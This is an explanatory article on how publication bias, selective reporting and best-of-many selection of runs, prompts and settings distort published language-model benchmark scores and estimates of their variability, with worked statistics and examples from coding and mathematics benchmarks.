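# Publication Bias and Selection Effects in Evaluations of Language-Model Reliability

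## Language-model reliability, error variability and publication bias

A language model's reliability is how dependably it answers correctly or completes the tasks people give it. Developers, academics and testing organisations measure reliability by running models on tests, but they do not publish every score. If they choose which scores to publish based on the results, the published record will be misleading about how well models perform and how much their errors vary. Statisticians have worried about this problem in other sciences since the 1950s, and they call its best-known form publication bias.

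### From test to score

Most reliability results come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking them. The model attempts each item in some configuration, which is everything the evaluator chooses apart from the model itself: the prompt, the sampling settings, any tools, the scoring method, and any software that lets the model work as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal instead of answering at once. A run is one attempt at an item or at the whole benchmark. The evaluator marks each attempt using an answer key, a set of software tests or a second language model acting as judge, then reports the share that passed.

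A careful evaluator adds a standard error, which estimates how far the score would typically move if someone repeated the test with a fresh sample of similar items. For a proportion p of n items answered correctly, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python programming problems. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or about 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) of roughly 42% to 58%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same example to show how little can be concluded from a small benchmark. Two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual significance test if the analysis ignores that both models faced the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold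 to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The formula assumes that each item is an independent draw from a large population of similar items. Many benchmarks break that assumption, for instance by asking several questions about the same passage. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 after accounting for this grouping, compared with 0.44 without it.

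An average also leaves out much of what people mean by "reliable". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limited damage when a failure happens. The paper measures consistency of outcome as the average of (2p − 1)² over items, where p is now the success rate on a single item. An agent that solves the same half of the items every time gets 1, while an agent with an even chance on every item gets 0, although both score 50% on average. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

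### Four kinds of error variability

The coding model DeepSWE-preview serves as an example throughout. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested it and two other models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. They ran every combination of model, agent software and sampling setting ten times.

Errors vary between runs. With a minimal agent program called nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the items on average, but individual runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%, although nothing was changed between them. Across all twelve combinations, the gap between the best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 points. Part of the cause is that models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Rounding and the way servers batch their work still produce small differences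 at a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then follows a different plan.

Errors also vary between items. In a fuller agent program, R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%. Given five attempts at each item, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. So it could be counted on for about one item in six, never solved nearly half, and sometimes solved the remaining 37%. Miller's way of separating the two kinds of variability is to write the variance of a score as the variance of the items' true success rates plus the average variance within an item, all divided by n. If success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, the item part is 1/12 and the run part is 1/6. Running every item twice then cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two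 thirds. (Researchers call the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs, as opposed to consistent mistakes, error incoherence.)

Whether variability between items counts as uncertainty depends on what the score is meant to estimate. The US standards agency NIST (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own items from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. Only estimates of the latter need to account for chance in which items were selected. NIST also shows that tasks with the same average score can differ in variability. A group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but their results on the table problems varied less between attempts at the same item and more between items.

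Variability between configurations can be much larger. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 in nano-agent reduced DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Devstral-2, another of the three models, solved 63.5% of the items when run in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that changing only the agent software moves scores on this benchmark by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, another test of coding agents, between the set-ups with the largest and smallest hardware allowances.

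The evidence on the effect of prompt wording is less settled. *Brittlebench* (2026) reworded the items of popular benchmarks without changing their meaning and found that both the scores and the ranking of models shifted. By contrast, Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with one model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread no wider than repeated runs of a single set-up would produce.

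The fourth kind is variability between studies. Suppose three teams each publish one score for DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified. One used R2E-Gym and reports 34%, another used nano-agent and reports 31%, and the third used nano-agent at temperature zero and reports 20%. A reader who sees only the scores finds a 14-point spread, though no team has made a mistake. A similar gap appeared in 2024, when Anthropic announced a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Epoch AI got 55%, give or take 3, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings. Such gaps are not typical, at least on that benchmark. In a later comparison covering eight developers' models, Epoch AI found no significant difference between its own scores and those the developers had published or endorsed, although with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the comparison would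 not have detected a discrepancy much below 4 points.

A single published score, such as 31.4%, does not show how much results vary. Measuring that variation requires a second run, marks for individual items, another configuration or another study. Evaluators calculate the standard error from p and n without observing the variation. It combines variation across runs and items and omits variation across configurations and studies. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured the effect of omitting configuration choices in two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that allowed for the choice of prompt and judge. In the safety test, the choice among three judge models alone accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average, and adding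 more items does not reduce that part.

### Heterogeneity between studies

Reviewers who want an overall answer combine studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of their results. They have to decide how much of the disagreement between studies is noise. Heterogeneity is the part that is not: real differences between the studies' true results, where a true result is the score a study would have reached with unlimited items and runs of the kind it used. The standard random-effects model writes the score yᵢ that study i reports as

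yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ, with Var(uᵢ) = τ² and Var(eᵢ) = sᵢ²

Here μ is the average true score over all studies, uᵢ is the difference between study i's true score and that average, and eᵢ is sampling noise with standard deviation sᵢ, the study's standard error. Tau-squared (τ²) is the variance of the true scores, so reported scores have a variance of τ² + sᵢ². If the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each study has a standard error of 4, reported scores have a standard deviation of √(100 + 16), or about 10.8 points. Quadrupling the number of items in every study halves the standard errors but lowers the standard deviation of reported scores only to about 10.2.

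Reviews of language models find high heterogeneity. Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions*, pooled 39 studies and found an average accuracy of 63.7%. They attributed 91.5% of the variation between results to heterogeneity (I²). For ChatGPT-4 alone, scores ranged from about 26% on 30 open-ended prosthodontics questions to about 94% on 16 general dentistry questions.

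Some of this spread reflects differences between models rather than publication bias. *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions*, a meta-analysis of 207 accuracy figures from biomedical tests, found that model version accounted for 56% of the variance. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 averaged 59% accuracy, GPT-4 82%, and OpenAI's later models 90%. A random-effects model can accommodate such differences, but it has no term for unpublished studies, whose absence can change the estimates of both μ and τ².

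### Selection, and results that go missing

The selection function is the probability that a result is reported, given what the result is. If the function is flat, every result is equally likely to be reported, so selection loses data but does not bias the sample. Bias can arise when the probability varies with the result. Publication bias occurs when a study's result affects whether the study is published. Selective reporting can occur even in a published study, when authors report some of their results and omit others because of what they show.

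Statisticians classify missing results by why they are missing. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. If these problems were unrelated to whether the models could have solved an item, the 477 give a fair estimate for the full set. If the missing items came mostly from one software project whose other items are known to be hard, an analyst can correct for that because the project is recorded, and the results still count as missing at random. They are missing not at random if their absence depends on the unseen outcomes even after the analyst has accounted for everything observed. Adjusting with the recorded data alone may then fail to correct the score. Because only 23 items are missing, the score on all 500 must fall within a range of 4.6 percentage points. No such range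 can be calculated for unpublished studies, because nobody knows how many there are.

Researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, and null otherwise. In *Publication Decisions and their Possible Effects on Inferences* (1959), the statistician Theodore Sterling found that only 2.7% of the papers using such tests in four leading psychology journals in 1955 reported a null result. He reasoned that if null results stay unpublished, other investigators will unknowingly repeat the same study until one of them gets a significant result by luck and publishes it. A literature could then consist largely of false conclusions even if every author acted honestly.

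The psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave the problem its lasting name twenty years later, in *The file drawer problem and tolerance for null results* (1979). In the extreme case, he wrote, journals hold the 5% of studies that were significant by chance, and laboratory file drawers hold the other 95%. He thought this extreme could be tested, and calculated how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn a published conclusion.

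### A count in political science

The largest recent count of published null results comes from political science. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used a language model to classify 101,475 articles published in 156 journals since 2010, after checking its coding against that of trained graduate students. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported at least one significant finding in the abstract, and 1.7% reported only null findings.

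To judge how odd that is, the authors worked out how many null results political scientists ought to get. They assumed that three quarters of the hypotheses are true, that a test detects a real effect 25% of the time (an average estimated for the discipline), and that it raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance of a null result on any one test is then

1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80

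A study with five independent tests would find no significant results about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33. To match the published share, each null result in such a study must have less than a 1% chance of being reported, and the study itself only about a 3.8% chance of being published with any null finding in its abstract. A null result has about a 5% chance of being reported when the same study also has a significant result. The model sets the corresponding probability for significant results at 1, so the selection function drops sharply at the significance threshold. These estimates depend on the assumptions, but under every reasonable combination tested, significant results were at least ten times as likely to appear as null results.

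The count covers only abstracts, so a null result that appears only on page 20 of a paper is counted as unreported. It also cannot distinguish results that authors never submitted from those that editors rejected. It measures the combined effect of this selection, which is severe.

Language-model evaluations probably have a selection function of another shape. Few of them turn on a significance test. Miller describes the prevailing attitude as "highest number is best", which suggests a probability of reporting that climbs with the score, while a newspaper may be as glad of a spectacular failure as of a record. There are also more places for a result to drop out than in Sterling's journals:

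- Configuration: an evaluator tries several prompts, settings or agent programs and reports the one that scored best.
- Model version: a developer tests a number of trial versions and publishes the score of one.
- Benchmark: a launch announcement includes the tests on which the new model does well.
- Item: the people who build or run a benchmark discard some of its items, sometimes because of how models answered them.
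- Study: a researcher leaves a dull result unwritten, or a journal turns it down.
- News story: reporters pass over ordinary performance in favour of a triumph or a disaster.

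## How selection changes the average and the spread of reported results

One equation describes all of these filters. Let f(y) be the density of the results that researchers obtain, meaning how common each result y is before anyone decides what to publish. Let w(y) be the selection function, the probability that a result of y reaches the reader. The density of reported results is then

g(y) = w(y) f(y) / ∫ w(t) f(t) dt

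The numerator is large for results that are both common and likely to survive. The integral is the share of all results that survive, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. If w is the same for every result, it cancels out and selection leaves the distribution unchanged. *Addressing Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis* (Saracini and Held, 2024) uses this relation to correct for selective reporting in medical trials.

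For any other w, let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of all the results obtained, and E(w) the share reported. The reported mean is E(wy)/E(w), and a little rearranging gives

reported mean = μ + Cov(w, y) / E(w)

reported variance = σ² + Cov(w, (y − μ)²) / E(w) − (reported mean − μ)²

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The average rises if higher results are more likely to appear. The variance grows if results far from the average are more likely to appear than results close to it, but it also shrinks by the square of the shift in the average. Selection can therefore make errors look more or less variable than they are, depending on which effect is larger.

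### One set of results under different filters

Suppose that many studies measure one language model's accuracy on the same kind of task, and their results follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 5 points. Error rates then average 30% and vary between studies by the same amount. Suppose also that true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and that each study has a standard error of 3 points, which corresponds to about 230 test items. The total variance of 25 is then the sum of 16 from real heterogeneity (τ²) and 9 from sampling noise. A reviewer who sees every study can recover τ² by subtracting 9 from 25.

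Now suppose researchers report only the results above 70%. What remains is a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with one side cut off. For a cut at c, with a = (c − μ)/σ, the formulas are

λ = φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

mean = μ + σλ

variance = σ²(1 + aλ − λ²)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. A cut at the mean has a = 0 and λ = √(2/π), or about 0.80. The reported mean is 74.0% and the variance is 25 × (1 − 2/π) = 9.1, a standard deviation of 3.0. When the reviewer subtracts 9 for sampling noise, almost nothing is left. The studies seem to agree nearly perfectly, on a figure that is 4 points too high.

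A preference for surprising results has the opposite effect and increases the spread. Suppose researchers write up only results more than one standard deviation from the mean, below 65% or above 75%, because they consider the rest uninteresting. The two sides balance, so the mean stays at 70%. The variance becomes σ²(1 + aλ) with a = 1 and λ = 1.53, which is 63.1, so the standard deviation is 7.9 points. The reviewer gets the average right but concludes that true scores have a standard deviation of 7.4 points instead of 4.

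| Results reported | Share of all results | Mean | Standard deviation | Reviewer's estimate of τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 70.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Only above 70 | 50% | 74.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Only above 75 | 16% | 77.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Only between 65 and 75 | 68% | 70.0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Only below 65 or above 75 | 32% | 70.0 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| All above 78.2, and 7% of the rest | 12% | 74.1 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

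Filters that shift the average in the same direction can affect the spread differently. The filter in the last row favours high scores, as the cut at 70 does, and produces almost the same average, but the standard deviation is more than twice as large. The filter removes most of the ordinary results, but enough remain to form a cluster around 70%, with a long tail of excellent results above it.

The same arithmetic applies to variability between runs, items or configurations, with f as the distribution of whichever results someone is choosing among.

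### The winner's curse

Language-model developers rarely need to apply a fixed threshold, because they can make several attempts and publish the best. An attempt might be a run, a configuration or a trial version of the model. Suppose one study from the example has a true score of 70% and a standard error of 3 points, and its authors make ten equally good attempts. Any differences between the ten scores are then noise. The chance that none of them is above 70% is 1 in 1,024, so the best score almost always overstates the true score.

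This filter fits the same equation. The authors report an attempt that scores y if the other k − 1 attempts all score lower. For independent attempts, the probability of that is F(y)^(k − 1), where F(y) is the chance that a single attempt scores below y. They report one attempt in k, so the integral equals 1/k, and the density of the winning score is

g(y) = k f(y) F(y)^(k − 1)

If the noise is normal with standard deviation s, the winner exceeds the true score by s × m(k) on average, where

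m(k) = ∫ z k φ(z) Φ(z)^(k − 1) dz

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general version of this integral that also covers the second-best score, the third-best and so on. Evaluating the integral for the best score numerically gives 0.56 for two attempts, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. In the example, the best of ten attempts averages 74.6%.

Winning scores also vary less than single attempts do, because teams replace unlucky scores with better ones and very lucky scores are rare. If single attempts have a standard deviation of 3 points and many teams each made ten attempts, their best scores would have a standard deviation of 0.59 × 3, or about 1.8 points. The usual 95% confidence interval doesn't account for selecting the best score, so an interval around the best of ten contains the true value only 78% of the time.

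Larger tests help. For the better of two equally good options with n observations each, *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives an average inflation of

√( (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2πn) )

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of single observations. It falls with the square root of n, and the same holds for ten attempts. Four times as many items would cut the inflation in the example from 4.6 points to 2.3.

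Real differences between the attempts also reduce the selection bias. The noise in the winning score cannot exceed the largest noise among the ten, and it is often smaller because a good attempt can win without much luck. Suppose a developer compares ten model versions whose true scores have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 4 points. The best observed score averages 77.7%. Of the 7.7 points above the mean, 4.9 come from real differences and 2.8 from luck, compared with 4.6 points of luck when all ten versions are equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) similarly proves that true differences can only reduce the selection bias when models' scores accumulate over a series of observations.

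The calculation so far treats the attempts as independent, which they seldom are. Attempts on the same benchmark face the same items, and a lucky draw of easy items raises all the scores together. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the score of attempt i can be written as

yᵢ = μ + s(√ρ G + √(1 − ρ) Zᵢ)

where G is the luck that all attempts share and Zᵢ is the luck of attempt i alone. Choosing the highest score exploits only Zᵢ, since G is the same for every candidate. The average inflation is therefore √(1 − ρ) × s × m(k). A correlation of 0.75 halves it. In Miller's example of evenly spread success rates, the choice of items accounts for a third of the variance, so ten reruns on the same items would have a correlation of one third. The inflation would then fall from 1.54 standard errors to 1.26. Correlation also weakens the effect on the spread: at 0.75, winning scores vary almost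 as much as single attempts, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points instead of 3.

Noise that isn't normally distributed can make the winner's curse worse, but only by a limited amount. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) compares the worst possible cases with the normal one. For ten independent attempts with equal standard errors, its bound on the average inflation is 2.12 standard errors. If the attempts may be positively correlated in any pattern, the bound rises to 2.85. Correlation therefore reduces the inflation when scores are normal and equally correlated, but not for every kind of noise.

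The winner's curse also distorts a review that combines many studies. Suppose every study in the example publishes the best of ten equally good, independent attempts. The mean reported score is then 74.6%, and the variance is 16 from real differences plus 3.1 from the remaining noise. A reviewer who trusts the published standard errors still subtracts 9 for noise and estimates τ at 3.2 points instead of 4. But if only half the studies report the best of ten and the rest report a single attempt, the gap between the two groups adds variance, and the estimate rises to 4.3. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the winner's curse to leaderboards, which rank such scores side by side.

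### What simulations show about heterogeneity

Meta-analysts long paid more attention to the inflated average than to the spread. The most detailed treatment of the spread comes from Augusteijn, van Aert and van Assen (2019), in *The effect of publication bias on the Q test*. They assumed that journals publish every result that is significant in the expected direction, and publish non-significant results with a relative probability q. If π is the share of studies that reach significance, and m₁ and m₀ are the average effects in significant and non-significant studies, then

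reported mean = ( q(1 − π)m₀ + πm₁ ) / ( q(1 − π) + π )

This is the general equation with a selection function that jumps from q to 1 at the significance threshold. The variance is the average of the squared effects, computed with the same weights, minus the square of the reported mean.

Augusteijn and her co-authors evaluated these formulas for every combination of 101 values of q, from 0 to 1, and 101 values of the true average effect, from zero to very large. They repeated this grid of 10,201 combinations for four levels of true heterogeneity and three patterns of study size. They also simulated 40,000 meta-analyses per combination to see how often Cochran's Q, the standard test for heterogeneity, gave the right answer.

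The results depend heavily on q. When the average effect is zero, there is no true heterogeneity and all studies are the same size, publishing only significant results leaves the published studies with just 14% of the variance that sampling noise alone should produce. Publishing a few percent of the non-significant studies as well raises the variance above its correct value. It peaks at about 1.7 times that value when q is 7%, then slowly returns to normal as q approaches 100%. The last row of the table applies this peak to the accuracy example. Briggs and colleagues estimate that q is 10% or less in political science, which is the range where the variance changes fastest with q.

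Underestimating heterogeneity was more common than overestimating it. When studies were equal in size and had no true heterogeneity, about 80% of the combinations showed less variation than sampling noise alone would produce. In the most extreme case, studies could look homogeneous even though real differences made up 77% of the variance before selection.

Selection raises estimates of heterogeneity, rather than lowering them, mainly when the true effect is small and some null results are published. Unequal study sizes also raise these estimates. A small study needs a larger observed effect to reach significance, so under selection small studies report larger effects on average than large ones, and this difference appears as heterogeneity in a meta-analysis. Selection has little influence in either direction when the true effect is so large that nearly every study is significant.

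Collecting more studies can worsen the Q test's errors. With 145 studies that had no real differences between them, the test wrongly detected heterogeneity between 0% and more than 99.9% of the time, depending on q and the average effect, instead of the expected 5%.

Augusteijn and colleagues also examined a published meta-analysis of 25 experiments on whether the physical experience of weight affects people's judgements of others. All 25 results were significant on a one-sided test, with a fairly large average effect of 0.57 standard deviations. The Q statistic was 4.7, when chance variation alone would give about 24. If the true effect were zero and only significant results were published, Q would average 6.3, with 95% of values between 3.4 and 11.2. The unusually close agreement between the experiments is therefore consistent with no true effect.

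Such extremes may be uncommon. Hönekopp and Linden (2022), in *Heterogeneity estimates in a biased world*, simulated 1,000 meta-analyses for each of 1,440 combinations of conditions, using sample sizes from real psychological research. They compared one-tailed selection, which favours significant results in the expected direction, with two-tailed selection, which favours significant results in either direction. Estimates of heterogeneity were mostly too low under one-tailed selection and mostly too high under two-tailed selection, as in the accuracy example. But the errors were small or moderate in most conditions, and much smaller than the errors in the average effect. They were milder than in the earlier study partly because selection in these simulations suppressed at most 80% of non-significant results, whereas the largest swings in the earlier study occur when journals suppress more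 than 90%.

Hönekopp and Linden also let their simulated researchers try several analyses and submit the one with the smallest p-value, a practice called p-hacking. P-hacking raised the heterogeneity estimates, and its effect and that of publication bias were additive.

Unlike these two studies, Saracini and Held used a selection function that rises smoothly, which is probably closer to how people choose benchmark scores. They simulated selective reporting in clinical trials. In their main setting, the probability of reporting an outcome was exp(−4p^1.5), where p is the one-sided p-value. An outcome at the 5% significance threshold had a 96% chance of being reported, one showing no effect had a 24% chance, and one pointing strongly in the wrong direction had about a 2% chance. They varied the number of studies (5, 15 or 30), the true effect and the heterogeneity, and repeated each setting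 3,200 times.

Estimates of τ² were generally too low. The exception was an analysis that used the exact selection function that had generated the gaps, but even that did not remove the bias when there were only five studies. Selection does not explain all of the underestimation, because maximum likelihood, the estimation method used, tends to give low values of τ² even without it. The average effect was most inflated when true heterogeneity was high, because a wider spread of true results gives selection a wider range to act on.

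### The Proteus phenomenon

Two-sided selection also occurs outside simulations. In *Early extreme contradictory estimates may appear in published research*, Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2005) proposed that the most extreme results on a question, in both directions, should appear early because controversy attracts investigators and editors. They called this the Proteus phenomenon, after the shape-changing Greek sea god.

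To test the idea, they took 44 meta-analyses of links between genes and diseases and 37 of health-care trials, and recalculated the variance between studies as results accumulated. At the first point where they could assess heterogeneity in the genetic research, the most favourable result that would ever appear was more likely than the least favourable one to have been published already, by 22 cases to 10. At the second point, the least favourable result was more likely to have appeared, by 15 cases to 5. Variance between the genetic studies then declined over time. The health-care trials showed no such sequence, which fits their view that it occurs only in fields where researchers can produce results quickly.

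*Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* attributes the pattern to what gets priority for publication. An impressive claim is published first. A strong contradiction is then more newsworthy than a confirmation or an inconclusive result, and later studies report results between the two extremes. Because selection changes over time, a review written early in the sequence will find far more disagreement than one written later. *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* interprets the pattern more favorably, as science correcting itself, since researchers naturally try to refute a claim once it becomes the accepted view.

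Pfeiffer, Bertram and Ioannidis (2011), in *Quantifying Selective Reporting and the Proteus Phenomenon*, measured selective reporting in 1,167 results on 102 genetic markers for Alzheimer's disease. They fitted a selection function with steps and assumed it was the same for every marker. In the first studies of a marker, non-significant results were only 44% as likely to be published as significant ones. In later studies, they were 84% as likely. Among non-significant early replications, those pointing the same way as the first study were 73% as likely to be published as those pointing the other way (95% confidence interval 55% to 96%).

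Without a correction, both the effect sizes and the variance between studies tended to be slightly too high. One would expect this when a study can make headlines by finding that a gene either raises or lowers the risk of a disease. The evidence for a bias towards contradiction is also weaker than the evidence that first studies exaggerate, because the upper end of its confidence interval is close to 100%.

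### Unknown filters and results that are not normal

In the accuracy example, f and w are known because they are invented. A reviewer of real studies sees only g, which depends on the product of f and w. If the published scores form the upper half of a bell curve, they might be what remains of a normal distribution after researchers dropped the lower half, or they might be the complete record of a lopsided distribution. The reviewer cannot tell which from the scores alone. Methods that estimate the selection function therefore assume a shape for f, usually the normal.

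Assuming that results are normally distributed can make a corrected average less accurate when they are not. In a simulation where the assumption was correct, *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) found that a standard selection model recovered the true average and detected the missing results. The paper then simulated results that were not normal, with a true average effect of 0 and a τ of 0.4. Publication bias raised the uncorrected average to 0.13. The selection model's correction raised it further, to 0.17, because the shape of the distribution produced a false estimate of selection in the opposite direction. The model also overestimated τ, at 0.48.

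Whether cutting off low results narrows the spread also depends on the shape of f. It does for the normal distribution because the tails thin out quickly. If results followed an exponential distribution, discarding everything below a threshold would leave the standard deviation unchanged, and with heavier tails it would increase. The narrowing may not hold for accuracy scores, which bunch up near 100% on easy benchmarks because they cannot exceed it. A review that mixes generations of models may also have several clusters of results instead of one bell curve.

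In a small review, estimates of heterogeneity can be misleading even when no studies are missing. Von Hippel (2014), in *Estimates of heterogeneity (I²) can be biased in small meta-analyses*, calculated that seven studies with no real differences produce an average I² of 12%, because the usual method rounds negative estimates up to zero. When the true I² is around 50%, the estimate tends to be too low. An unexpectedly low or high I² from a handful of studies is therefore weak evidence of selection.

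## Choosing prompts, runs and settings after seeing the scores

Evaluators usually try several configurations before they publish a score. Some trial and error is necessary because a confusing prompt or a length limit that cuts off answers makes a model look worse than it is. The published score becomes biased when the evaluator compares configurations on the same items used to compute it and publishes only the best result.

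Suppose an evaluator tests DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers), on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from a US mathematics competition for school students. The evaluator tries three prompts and keeps the best, then tries several temperatures with that prompt and keeps the best. The evaluator then reruns the test with different random seeds, the numbers that start the model's random sampling, and keeps only the best run. Finally, the evaluator compares two scoring rules, one of which accepts answers in more formats, and reports the higher score. The standard error reported with that score does not account for these choices.

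Rerunning a model and reporting only the best score can raise the result substantially. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran this model ten times in one configuration. It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The best of ten such runs would average about 36%, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. DeepScaleR, the same model after further training, averaged 37.0%, so picking the best run could raise the score nearly as much as that training did. The standard error reported with the 36% would be about 9 points, the same as if the evaluator had run the model once. Readers would not see the nine lower scores or how much the runs varied.

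### Variation between runs

How much researchers can gain by selecting lucky scores depends mainly on how many items a test has and how many attempts go into each score. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models 20 times each and found that scores on AIME'24, where one problem is worth 3.3 points, varied by up to 15 points. Averaging over several attempts reduces this variation. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) and *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), which present methods for improving mathematical reasoning, averaged 8 and 32 attempts per problem, respectively. The table compares their evaluations with two tests of coding agents, one by Bjarnason and colleagues and one from *AgentLens* (2026), and with *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video.

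| Study | Model | Test | Attempts per item in each score | Repeats | Standard deviation between repeats (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | AIME'24, 30 items | 1 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | MATH500, 500 items | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| *Stepwise Think-Critique* | Its own model | AIME'24, 30 items | 8 | 16 | 2.0 |
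| *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* | Three versions of one model | AIME'24, 30 items | 32 | 3 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Three models in two agent programs | SWE-bench Verified, 500 items | 1 | 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1 as a coding agent | Quality index from 0 to 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.9 |
| *VANTAGE-Bench* | Qwen3-VL-8B at temperature 0 | Five image and video tasks | 1 | 3 | Under 0.5 |

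If attempts are independent, averaging k of them divides the standard deviation by √k. A standard deviation of 4.8 points for a single attempt would then fall to 1.7 with 8 attempts and 0.8 with 32, close to the measured values even though the models differ. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) gives similar figures over eight repeats: under 5 points on AIME, under 2 on GPQA and under 0.5 on the other benchmarks it used.

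SWE-bench Verified has as many items as MATH500, but its scores varied more. One likely reason is that agent runs diverge early. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the model Qwen3-32B, both at temperature zero, that produced the same first 93 tokens (word fragments) and then differed by a few words. The first run then searched a single file and the second a whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug. The median standard deviation in their data was 1.5 points. With that much variation, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and about 36 for a 1-point improvement.

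An agent's average score can stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks change. The GLM-5.1 agent's index hardly moved over five runs, but for half of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two identical runs of a web-development agent at temperature zero, and the results for 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

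This kind of instability also lets the evaluator choose a scoring rule. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on 107 operations-research tasks. The agent solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 every time. The same runs could be reported as a score of 44% or 13%, depending on whether one success is enough to count a task as solved.

These measurements show how much room there is for selection, but not how often authors take advantage of it. At least one paper, *Stepwise Think-Critique*, did not. It first reported a score of 27.9% on AIME'24, and its 16 repeats later averaged 27.7%. On AMC'23, another competition test, its first score was almost 2 points below the later average.

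Other results have held up less well. OpenRS is a set of three further-trained versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, and its developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated them, the versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, which was not significantly better than the original model's 28.7%. Lucky runs, different settings or a poorly configured baseline could explain why the reported gains were larger. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) attributes disagreements between published scores on AIME 2025 to variation between runs.

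### Variation between prompts and settings

Averaging over runs does not remove the effect of the settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 with each of the nine models on three tests, averaging over ten runs for the two smaller tests and three for MATH500. Average scores shifted by up to 15 points. If all eleven temperatures were equally good, noise would typically leave a gap of about 5 points between the best and worst ten-run averages on AIME'24, so most of the 15 points is probably real. In a similar experiment with top_p, a setting that restricts the model to its more likely next words, scores shifted by up to 8 points. That evidence is weaker because 8 points is the largest shift among 27 combinations of model and test, and chance alone might produce one nearly that large.

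Hardware and evaluation software can also affect scores. The same model's score on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points between five computing clusters. Two evaluation programs both gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B 26.6%, but they gave S1.1-7B 22.2% and 17.7%. With only three runs in each program, chance could explain the difference for S1.1-7B.

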